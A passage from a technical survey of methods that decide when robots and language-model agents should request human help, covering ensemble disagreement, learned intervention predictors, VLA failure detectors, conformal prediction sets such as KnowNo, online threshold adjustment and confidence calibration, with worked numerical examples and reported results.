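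The timing of requests also differed. In one run, the charger began to slip from the gripper, and the robot with the diffusion trigger requested help at 9.1 seconds. ThriftyDAgger's robot requested help at 14.7 seconds, after dropping the charger, and the ensemble's robot never requested it.

Diffusion loss can miss choices between familiar actions that do need a person. At the house with two side doors, the robot may have seen deliveries to both, so either plan would have a low loss even though only one door is right. Ensemble disagreement would probably trigger a request at both the doors and the obstacle, and diffusion loss at neither, so neither score separates the choice that matters from the one that doesn't.

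### Learning when a person would step in

The more recent *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* returns to SafeDAgger's idea of predicting the expert, training a network to score how likely the expert is to intervene. The expert first watches two runs and corrects the agent. The network then learns to give −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to the agent's actions wherever they differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. Further training spreads high scores back to the states that lead up to a mistake, so the agent can ask for help before making it.

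In one example from a driving simulator, the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert saw a need to intervene, but ensemble disagreement gave no warning. Later, disagreement triggered a request for help on a bend that the agent could already handle.

With the same 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the new method's agents completed 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%. EnsembleDAgger's agents completed 60% and ThriftyDAgger's 58%. In a grid of rooms and doors, the new method reached 63% with about 400 expert actions, while the other two reached 38% and 42% with 2,000.

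The experts in these tests were neural networks. During the initial supervised runs, they intervened whenever the agent's action differed from theirs by more than a set amount, as the method assumes. Real people may tolerate a large difference in open space but correct a tiny one near a child, so ThriftyDAgger's objection about precision still applies.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes the stakes in its model of when a person intervenes. The person compares the value of their own action with the value they expect from the robot's, and intervenes if the difference outweighs the effort. The probability of intervening is $\Phi(\Delta-c)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value, $c$ is the effort and $\Phi$ is again the area under the normal curve. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. If the expected difference is 3 for a glass jar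 and 1 for a plastic one, and the effort is 2, the probability that the person intervenes is 84% for glass and 16% for plastic.

The model also treats the absence of an intervention as evidence that the person was content with what they expected the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to train the robot rather than to trigger requests for help, but a robot with a trigger based on it would ask more readily where mistakes are serious.

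### Detectors for current robots

Computation time grows in proportion to the number of policies. In Lee and colleagues' pushing task, each round of training and threshold-setting took 0.54 hours with diffusion loss, and a five-policy ensemble took 7.8 times as long. The problem is worse for vision-language-action models, which can have billions of parameters, so researchers often draw several actions from one model instead of training several models. The spread of those actions differs slightly from disagreement among policies, because a single policy may vary its actions in a familiar but ambiguous state and repeat the same bad action in an unfamiliar one.

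*SAFE* (2025) compared the spread of ten sampled actions with a small network trained on the robot model's internal features from successful and failed runs. Across four combinations of model and simulator, on tasks new to the detector, the spread separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.71, while two versions of the network scored 0.77 and 0.78. The spread did better in one of the four combinations, but it requires sampling ten actions per decision instead of one.

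*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the training of such networks. Earlier methods often labelled every step of a failed run as a failure, including the good steps before anything went wrong. The new method requires only that the highest failure score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one, and that scores be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The network thus learns roughly where each failure began without anyone labelling that moment.

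Both methods need recorded failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by combining two checks. One measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data. The other compares successive plans, which overlap because a robot often plans further ahead than it acts. If it plans 20 steps, carries out 10 and plans again, the last 10 steps of the old plan should roughly match the first 10 of the new one. A lasting mismatch suggests trouble, but a brief one may only mean that the robot has switched to passing an obstacle on the other side.

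The second check divides the mismatch by the robot's recent movement, because the same error matters more in slow, precise work. This partly answers the objection that disagreement doesn't measure how much precision a task needs, though a robot can also move quickly where precision matters.

The table compares these checks with methods that take 32 samples per step. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks. A detector that catches every failure without a false alarm scores 1.

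| Signal | Samples per step | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled actions | 32 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Diffusion loss | 32 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Change in the spread between successive plans | 32 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Feature distance and plan mismatch | 1 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

No signal was best for both models. The combined check worked well for both and added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to a decision that took 77 or 136 milliseconds. Seligmann and colleagues had to evaluate the 32-sample methods on recordings because none was fast enough to run while the robot moved.

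### Mistakes that every policy shares

Policies can agree and all be wrong. Suppose the five policies propose 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, but the right angle is −10. Their average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{(10-(-10))^2}_{\text{shared error}}+\underbrace{0.4}_{\text{disagreement}}=400.4.$$

Ensemble disagreement measures only the second part, about a thousandth of the total, so the trigger doesn't fire.

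The policies are likely to share errors because they usually have the same design, read the same sensors and learn from samples of the same demonstrations. If five policies were each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong together once in 100,000 decisions, but if the mistakes came from a fault in the demonstrations, this could happen in one decision in ten. Adding more policies trained on the same data would make the estimate of their disagreement more precise, but wouldn't reveal the fault.

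Checking one policy against itself has the same weakness. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because the policy's features look normal and its plans match each other.

Detecting a mistake that all the policies share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a record of what people did or whether the task succeeded. SafeDAgger, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism and *SAFE* all learn from such evidence, so they can flag an action even when every policy would agree on it. However, they can only detect mistakes that resemble those in their records, so all three may still miss an error that no one has yet corrected or noticed.

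## Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses a record of past decisions to set the threshold at which an agent asks for help. An engineer collects decisions with known right answers, checks how much probability the agent gave each right answer, and uses this to work out which options the agent should keep in future decisions. As long as new decisions resemble the old ones, the kept options will include the right answer at a rate the engineer chooses, even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated.

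### From 19 examples to a cut-off

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers have 19 such past decisions and want the robot to leave the right answer out of its prediction set in at most 10% of new ones. For each past decision, they calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the robot assigned to the right answer. The score is 0.05 if that probability was 0.95, and 0.79 if it was 0.21.

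The engineers then sort the 19 scores and take the 18th smallest. If that score is 0.79, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.21. The options it keeps form the conformal prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The engineers take the 18th of the 19 scores because a new decision adds a 20th, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The set leaves out the right answer only if the new score comes 19th or 20th, a probability of 2/20, or 10%. With $N$ examples and an error target of $\varepsilon$, the engineers take the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$. A target of 1% requires at least 99 examples, because with fewer that position is past the end of the list.

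This argument works for any model. A poor model often assigns low probabilities to right answers, which lowers the cut-off, so the robot keeps more options and usually asks for help more often.

### Two bowls and a microwave

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's main example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a metal bowl and a plastic one.

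The KnowNo system has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". As in other multiple-choice systems, the model then assigns a probability to each option's letter, so an option's length doesn't distort the comparison.

The model scored the plastic bowl at 0.44, the metal bowl at 0.41, and every other possible step at 0.08 or less. With a cut-off of 0.21, only the two bowls stayed in the prediction set, so the robot asked which one the person meant.

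### Wide gaps that ask and narrow gaps that act

The bowls were nearly tied, so a trigger based on the margin would probably have handed control to a human too. But a conformal trigger can hand over control even when the margin is wide, and can let the system act when it is narrow.

| Two highest probabilities | Margin | Options kept at a cut-off of 0.21 | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 and 0.41 | 0.03 | 2 | Asks |
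| 0.60 and 0.22 | 0.38 | 2 | Asks |
| 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | Acts |

In the last row, the other three options might have probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. If these figures were accurate, the robot would be wrong three times out of four, yet it would act without asking.

In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the agent acts if the probability of its best option reaches the cut-off and that of its second best does not. If both do, it asks a person to choose. If neither does, the set is empty and the case goes to a full manual review. The trigger therefore depends on how probable the second-best option is, rather than on how far it is behind the best. If the cut-off is above 0.5, two options cannot both reach it, so the agent hands over control only when the set is empty, and the rule becomes a threshold on the top probability.

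With only two options and a cut-off below 0.5, the trigger measures closeness to the decision boundary. The runner-up has a probability of at least 0.21 exactly when the margin is 0.58 or less. Chow's rule gives the same threshold if the cost of asking and the person's error rate add up to 0.21. Conformal prediction instead derives the threshold from a chosen error rate, so a strict target may prompt many questions to prevent mistakes that hardly matter.

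### What the guarantee covers

The set is guaranteed to contain the right option in at least 90% of new tasks, on average, if they resemble the calibration tasks. This guarantee doesn't apply to each kind of task separately. If nine tasks in ten are easy and their sets always contain the right option, the sets for the remaining tasks could miss it every time without violating the guarantee.

The robot can be right less than 90% of the time when it acts alone, even if its prediction sets contain the right option 90% of the time. Suppose it acts alone on 40 tasks out of 100 and asks for help on the other 60, and the set leaves out the right option in 10 of the 100. If all 10 misses are among the 40, the robot is wrong on a quarter of the tasks it does alone.

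The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 examples, about one calibration set in a hundred would produce a cut-off so high that the true rate was 70% or less. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by using 400 examples and calibrating for a higher rate than they needed. With that many, calibrating for 89% is enough to be 99% sure of achieving at least 85%.

Ren and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about task success by assuming that the person always answers correctly. When the robot asks, the person picks the right option if it is in the set and otherwise stops the robot, which counts as a failure. If the person sometimes picks the metal bowl, the success rate can fall below the target even though the sets are correct.

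They also show that the sets are as small as possible on average if the model's probabilities are accurate. But a small average size doesn't necessarily mean few requests for help. A robot that keeps two options in 40% of tasks and one in the rest averages 1.4 options. A robot that keeps five options in 10% of tasks and one in the rest has the same average but asks for help only a quarter as often.

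### Plans with several steps

If the prediction set at each step of a three-step plan has a 90% chance of containing the right option, and misses are independent, all three sets contain the right option only 73% of the time. The robot's earlier actions also affect the situations it faces later, so its steps are not independent draws from the same pool of tasks.

KnowNo calibrates on whole plans, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. If the correct steps had probabilities of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, the plan's score is 0.35. The engineers calculate a cut-off from these scores and apply it at every step. If the least probable correct step passes the cut-off, the others pass too, so a 90% guarantee covers the whole plan.

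The calibration plans assume that every earlier step was correct. This is enough because the robot is following such a plan until its first mistake, and after that the plan has already failed. Longer plans are more likely to include a weak step, which tends to lower the cut-off and make the robot ask more often.

Some instructions have several acceptable answers. If a person asks for a soda, either a Coke or a Sprite may do. Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee to these cases by calibrating on whichever acceptable option the model rates highest. But if both drinks pass the cut-off, the robot still asks for help, so KnowNo can interrupt people when either choice would be fine.

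### How often KnowNo asked

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as putting a block "next to" a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind. KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. Asking the language model directly whether it was certain worked well at some success rates, but gave the user no way to choose the rate. Running the model with 20 different prompts and counting its answers also worked well when the target was lower, but it took 20 times as long, and sometimes none of the 20 answers was right.

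On real robots, Ren and colleagues mainly compared their method with Simple Set, which adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability passes a threshold. They adjusted that threshold so that both methods produced correct plans equally often. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. In the other, a mobile robot carried out single instructions in an office kitchen.

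| Test | Trigger | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | None |

A robot using KnowNo asked for help less often than one using Simple Set, but it still asked often. Per 100 kitchen tasks, it made 67 requests and produced about 25 more correct plans than a robot that never asked. In roughly 40 of those 67 cases, the answer probably didn't affect whether the plan was correct. When sorting food, the robot asked at least once in 92% of runs. Ren and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

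The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks despite a target of 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not failures in carrying it out, such as dropping a bottle. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly.

Ren and colleagues also replaced their original model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The share of correct plans stayed at 87% because people made up for the weaker model by helping more often. The robot's requests for help rose from 67% to 86% of tasks.

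### When new decisions stop resembling old ones

The ranking argument requires the old and new decisions to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. An agent can break this condition by changing its behaviour. If engineers calibrate the delivery robot while it waits for large gaps in traffic, then retrain it to use smaller ones, the old examples no longer represent the situations it meets.

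*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the agent knows exactly how its new policy differs from its old one. If the old policy crossed in 10% of cases like the current one and the new policy would cross in 30%, each past crossing counts three times in the estimate of the new policy's risk, and each past wait counts about 0.78 times (0.7/0.9).

An agent that tested many policies this way and chose the boldest one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated. To avoid this, Prinster and colleagues start from the safe policy and move gradually towards the new one, stopping before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for error, exceeds the user's limit. Their method assumes that the agent's environment does not change. They tested it on answering medical questions, choosing data to learn from and designing molecules,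 but not on handing decisions to people.

In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), a person and an assistant exchange lists of possible answers over several rounds. Each list from the assistant may change what the person proposes next, so examples collected in advance can go out of date. The assistant therefore adjusts its cut-offs for including answers after each problem, when it learns the right answer. This limits how often it drops a right answer the person already had or fails to add one they missed, without any assumptions about how people behave.

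### Adjusting the cut-off during use

Such online methods raise or lower the cut-off according to recent mistakes. In robotics, the difficulty is that the robot learns the right action only when a person steps in or answers a request. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, deal with this by giving more weight to the steps where the robot does see the right action:

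$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma}{p_t}\left(\text{err}_t-\alpha\right).$$

Here $q_t$ is the half-width of an interval around the robot's proposed action, $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\gamma$ controls how quickly $q_t$ changes. The error term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the probability that the robot sees the expert's action at that step. If the robot doesn't see it, $q_t$ stays the same.

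With $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $p_t=0.2$, each observed miss widens the interval by 0.045 on each side and each observed success narrows it by 0.005. These changes balance at one miss for every nine successes, the target rate. The method achieves this rate in the long run without requiring exchangeability, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

With ConformalDAgger, the robot requests help when the interval becomes too wide. In simulation, it learned to move a cup to a goal, and in the fifth round the expert began to prefer a different goal. The share of steps with expert input then rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, probably because the policies had all learned the old goal and still agreed on it. ConformalDAgger and the older methods performed similarly both when the expert's preference stayed the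 same and when only the robot's starting position changed.

In a test with a real robot arm, a person first taught the robot to wipe a whiteboard in straight lines, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested much more help after the switch and learned a clearer zigzag than two of the three older methods. The third, LazyDAgger, requested help at similar moments in only some runs, so it collected too few examples of the new movement.

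The expert also gave input on about 20% of steps, chosen at random. Without this input, a robot with a narrow interval might never request input and so never detect that the expert had changed.

Kiyani and colleagues solve this problem by having the agent request help at random, with a small probability $\mu$, when the estimated value of support is below their threshold. If $\mu$ is 0.05, each random request counts 20 times when the agent adjusts the threshold, because it represents about 20 similar cases. The agent lowers the threshold when it finds that it has been missing too much useful help.

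This limits the share of useful help the agent misses, without assuming that the data stay the same. In the paper's experiments, the share settled at the target on all four tasks. The formal guarantee is much weaker over short periods. With $\mu=0.05$ and 95% confidence, even after 100,000 occasions when help would have been useful, the guarantee allows the share to exceed the target by about 9 percentage points. After 1,000 occasions, it allows such a large excess that it rules out almost nothing.

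### Calibrating the decision itself

A prediction set may include uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. If the delivery robot can't tell which way a pedestrian 50 metres behind it will turn, a wide set of possible paths is accurate, but the robot has no reason to stop because of it.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust the agent's caution directly. Let $\lambda_t$ measure how boldly it acts, $\ell_t$ be the loss that follows, between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ be the average loss the user will accept. After each decision, the agent updates its boldness:

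$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\varepsilon-\ell_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A large loss makes the agent more cautious, and a small one makes it slightly bolder.

The average loss after $t$ decisions is then at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t},$$

provided that some level of caution, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, always brings the average loss down to an acceptable level within $K$ steps. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $\eta$ is 0.1, $K$ is 5 and the agent starts 1 unit above the safe level. After 300 decisions, its average loss is at most 0.10, and after 1,500 it is at most 0.06.

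The proof does not require exchangeability, but it does require that a safe level exist, and there may not be one for a robot in the middle of the road. Even when there is, a rare disaster can still occur while the average stays low.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the direct method by planning a robot's route through a crowd in a recorded video. The comparison method built prediction sets around pedestrians and steered around them. It took 25 to 27 seconds to reach the goal and hit someone at all three of its settings. The direct method took 16 to 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of its four settings, failing only when it adjusted too slowly.

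A wrong prediction about any pedestrian, even one far away, made the prediction sets grow, and they often left the robot with no route. The robot then stood still, and some of the recorded pedestrians walked into it. Real pedestrians would probably have walked around it, so the test may exaggerate the danger of stopping. The longer journey times are better evidence that prediction sets can make an agent too cautious.

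### Triggers for language-model agents

Chatbots often have to decide whether to answer a question or ask for clarification. *Conf-Gen* (2026) has a language model rate how ambiguous the question is and calibrates a threshold on that rating. The calibration guarantees that, at a rate the designer chooses, the chatbot will have asked enough clarifying questions before it answers. In tests on a dataset of questions and clarifications, a higher rate required more clarifying questions.

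Wang and colleagues used conformal sets to decide when a group of models should pass a question to a person. Three models answered multiple-choice questions, read each other's reasoning and revised their probabilities over four rounds. The system averaged the probabilities and built a set of answer options with a 5% error target. On the main benchmark, all three models ended up agreeing on the wrong answer to 586 questions. For 81.9% of these, the set did not contain exactly one option, so the system would have passed the question to a person instead of acting on the wrong answer.

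Simple thresholds on the top probability or entropy caught about as many of these errors. The conformal method's main advantages were its guarantee and the shortlist it gave the person to choose from. The guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round with a single option, because that system gets several chances to reach a single option by luck.

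The same team tried to judge each case more individually in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The system looks up past questions with a similar top probability and margin, and checks how often the models answered them correctly. It lowers that rate to allow for chance and for differences between the questions, and acts only if the result is high enough. A narrow margin doesn't trigger a request for human help if the models usually answered similar questions correctly.

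This caution requires a lot of data. With the team's settings, the allowance for chance is about 0.08 even with 512 similar cases, so a perfect record on them would support an accuracy of only 92%. On the datasets where the system acted, it handled up to 84% of questions alone, with up to 96% accuracy. It used only 9% to 12% of its permitted errors, but the team had chosen the limits so that it would use no more than 10% on held-out training data. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how similar the past cases are.

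A shortlist can also be a first step towards a decision, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. Their system asks a language model which of 5, 10 or 20 responses a person would prefer. The system shortlists responses using conformal prediction, then picks the favourite only if it leads the rest of the shortlist by a large enough margin. A similar rule could let a robot act when its options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.22, where KnowNo would ask for help.

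The two steps help because confidence becomes less informative as the number of options grows. The team measured how often a stricter confidence threshold reduced agreement with people. For one model on a summarisation dataset, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty. When the model chose from a shortlist, the rate with twenty candidates was 2%. If the shortlist contains the person's choice 90% of the time, and the second step is right 90% of the time when it does, the combined guarantee is 81%. That figure depends on the shortlist being at least as reliable when the margin is large, which the team checked in experiments but did not prove.

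Calibration can also fail when agents influence one another. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026), prediction sets calibrated to include the right answer 90% of the time included it only 74% of the time after the models read messages from other agents that all supported the same wrong answer. On a group of questions where the models had been less confident, the rate fell from 87% to 47%. The questions had not changed, so checking for unfamiliar questions would not have revealed the problem.

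Pressure from other agents can turn a near-tie into a confident mistake. Suppose an agent keeps every option with a probability above 0.21 and asks a human if more than one remains. It first gives the right option 0.45 and a wrong one 0.40, so it asks. After reading the other agents' messages, it gives them 0.15 and 0.80, so it keeps only the wrong option and acts on it.

Hu and Su tested the rule of acting only when the prediction set contains a single option, using a group of four models. When the messages had changed the group's answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer in 12% of cases, compared with 71% for a larger model working alone. Calibrating the group for 95% coverage instead of 90% reduced its rate to 2%, but the group then acted without a human on only 2.6% of all questions under pressure, down from 9.2%.

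## Calibration and the choice of threshold

A trigger compares a score with a threshold. The score must rank risky decisions above safe ones, or no threshold can separate them. If the designer wants to set the threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the effort of human review, each score must also match the actual error rate of the decisions that receive it.

An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence separating reliable decisions from unreliable ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the delivery robot is right on 80% of its decisions and reports a confidence of 0.80 for every one. Its confidence matches its record but gives no clue to which decisions are wrong. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, make the same point about a predictor that outputs the average rate for every input. Now suppose the robot reports 0.99 on decisions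 it always gets right and 0.98 on decisions it gets right 60% of the time. The 0.98 is far too high, but a threshold of 0.985 still separates the two groups.

Miscalibrated confidence does harm when the agent uses it to weigh the expected loss from acting against the loss from asking. Suppose the robot reports 0.90 confidence on a group of decisions but is right on only 75% of them. The operator is always right, and asking causes 0.15 times the loss of a mistake. The robot calculates an expected loss of 0.10 from acting, which is less than 0.15, so it acts. The true expected loss from acting is 0.25, so it should ask. Over 1,000 such decisions, it makes 250 mistakes, whereas asking every time would have caused a loss equivalent to 150 mistakes.

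### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of wrong numbers is the expected calibration error. An engineer sorts past decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ decisions fall in bin $m$. An error of 0.07 means stated confidence is off by 7 percentage points on average.

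Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that the calibration error depends on how the engineer draws the bins and is unreliable on small test sets. A low average error can also hide a fault near the threshold, which matters for a trigger. If the overconfident group above makes up 5% of the robot's decisions and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the calibration error is only 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, but the trigger makes the wrong choice on every decision in the group.

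Calibration can also change during a task. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) compared robot policies' confidence with whether they went on to complete simulated tasks. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that a policy can have high confidence in its next movement even after it has ruined the task.

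### Error rate against autonomy

An engineer can check how well a score ranks decisions by plotting the agent's error rate against the share of decisions it takes alone, starting with the most confident. Suppose the agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions. If its 50 most confident decisions contain 3 of those mistakes, it can take half its decisions alone with an error rate of 6%. With a useless score, those 50 would contain about 10 mistakes, and the error rate would stay at about 20% however many decisions the agent handed over.

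Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, drew these curves for 16 agents, each of which audited 750 patient records. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agents gave each verdict with a confidence. The team measured how well confidence ranked the verdicts by AUROC, here the chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one. Accuracy and ranking quality were almost uncorrelated across the agents (−0.12).

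The team then looked for the threshold that would send the fewest cases to review while keeping the agent and its reviewers right at least 76% of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of new cases that this threshold sent to review.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy on most confident half | Cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 83.7% | 29.6% |
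| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 79.8% | 61.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 79.8% | 33.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 74.5% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes. Qwen-3.7-Plus's confidence ranked its cases best of all 16 agents, but it still needed far more review than MiniMax-M3 because a threshold can't divide cases with the same stated confidence. Its nearest usable threshold overshot the target, with an estimated 87% of cases right. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different confidence levels, and it met the target only when every case was reviewed.

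Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians review any cases. The review figures are therefore useful for comparing agents but may be wrong for a real hospital.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple repair for overconfidence. The engineer divides all the network's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

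$$p=\text{softmax}(z/T).$$

The engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the right answers in a held-out set the highest probability overall. If the delivery robot's raw scores for crossing and waiting are 2.2 and 0, it reports a 0.90 probability for crossing. With $T=2$, the scores become 1.1 and 0, and it reports 0.75. It would now correctly ask in the example above.

Dividing the scores by $T$ never changes which option scores highest, so the robot is right as often as before. With two options, it doesn't change how decisions rank by confidence either, so the curve of error rate against autonomy stays the same. The engineer could have got the same behaviour by moving the threshold, since asking a human when confidence is below 0.85 on the new scale is the same as asking when it is below 0.97 on the old one.

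With more options, adjusting the temperature can change the ranking. The robot's top probability was 0.50 at the fork described earlier and 0.45 at the roadworks. A temperature of 0.5, which an engineer might use for an underconfident robot, raises these to 0.52 and 0.66, so the fork now ranks as the riskier of the two. Whether the new ranking is better depends on the data.

A single temperature can't correct the confidence of a robot that is overconfident at dusk and underconfident at noon. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error varied by up to a factor of two between the components of a robot's movement. Using a related method that fits a slope and an offset to the confidence, they found that correcting each component separately gave a lower calibration error than one correction for the whole movement, by almost 20% in some cases. They also averaged a policy's confidence over 20 rewordings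 of the instruction, which cut the error by up to roughly 40% without changing what the robot did.

### One network or several, before and after a shift

Most published comparisons are between one network's top probability and the averaged probabilities of several networks, in image classifiers. When there are only two options, the results also apply to margins. They are less relevant to disagreement between networks over a steering angle. That disagreement isn't a probability, and it isn't calibrated until an engineer matches it to past error rates.

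Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs, adding simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. Temperature scaling worked on clean images. At the middle level of cloud, however, it left the average calibration error of encoders trained on satellite or aerial images almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before scaling. The temperature had been fitted to images with clear skies, so it did not account for cloud.

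Ensembles improved calibration somewhat, but not reliably. For one encoder, they lowered the calibration error by 0.026 at the middle level of cloud and raised it by 0.027 at the heaviest. The members of each ensemble shared an encoder and differed only in a small final classifier, which may have limited the benefit. Another type of final classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

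The ranking of cases by confidence also broke down, which is a worse problem for triggers. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. This gain disappeared as the images got worse, and for the most overconfident encoders, setting those cases aside lowered accuracy. Changing the temperature or threshold cannot fix this, because the mistakes are no longer concentrated among the low-confidence cases. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the network's internal features instead, as several of the robot monitors described earlier do, but they did not test whether this would help.

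Ensembles do better when their members are separate networks. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs, then tested them on familiar and heavily corrupted images. They also tested BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive method whose members share most of their weights. The disagreement score in the table is 0 when all members give the same probabilities.

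| Method | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, corrupted | Disagreement, familiar | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.034 | 0.323 | – | – |
| Separate networks | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The ensemble of separate networks was better calibrated in both conditions, and its disagreement rose almost fivefold on corrupted images, as a trigger needs. But it classified only 57.5% of the corrupted images correctly, and its calibration error of 0.206 means its confidence was still off by about 21 points. BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network, so a designer who shares weights to save computation should check that the members can still disagree.

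Real changes in conditions produce similar results. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Ensembles of three were better calibrated than their members before and after the shift. Scaling each member's temperature before averaging worked better after a shift, while scaling the average usually worked better in familiar conditions. Adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set helped single networks, though it sometimes made calibration worse on familiar images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) had already found that temperature scaling worked well under small shifts and much less well under large ones, where ensembles did better.

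### Thresholds from percentiles

Designers often avoid the calibration problem by setting the threshold at a percentile of past scores, as ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger do. If 5% of the delivery robot's past margins were below 0.12, a threshold of 0.12 gives a request rate of 5%, whether or not the margins are calibrated.

A threshold of 0.12, set at the 5th percentile of past margins, makes the robot ask for help 5% of the time only while conditions stay the same. In the first snow of winter, 30% of margins might fall below 0.12, and the operator would get six times as many requests. If the robot is overconfident in snow, the share might instead drop to 2%, and the robot would ask less often while making more mistakes. Recalculating the percentile from recent margins would bring the rate back to 5%, but the robot would then act alone in some situations where it used to ask. A conformal quantile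 is also a percentile, but it is taken over the scores of right answers, so it fixes how often the prediction set contains the right answer rather than how often the robot asks.

The threshold for low confidence may also depend on the stage of the task. Zollo and Zemel sketched a rule that stops a robot arm when its confidence is in the lowest 10% for that stage and the arm is within a few inches of an object. In one simulated run, the rule could have stopped the arm before it knocked over a wine bottle. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp that succeeded. Zollo and Zemel measured each stage as a percentage of the finished run, whose length wouldn't be known while a robot is working, so a real version would need another way to track progress.

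### Thresholds from costs

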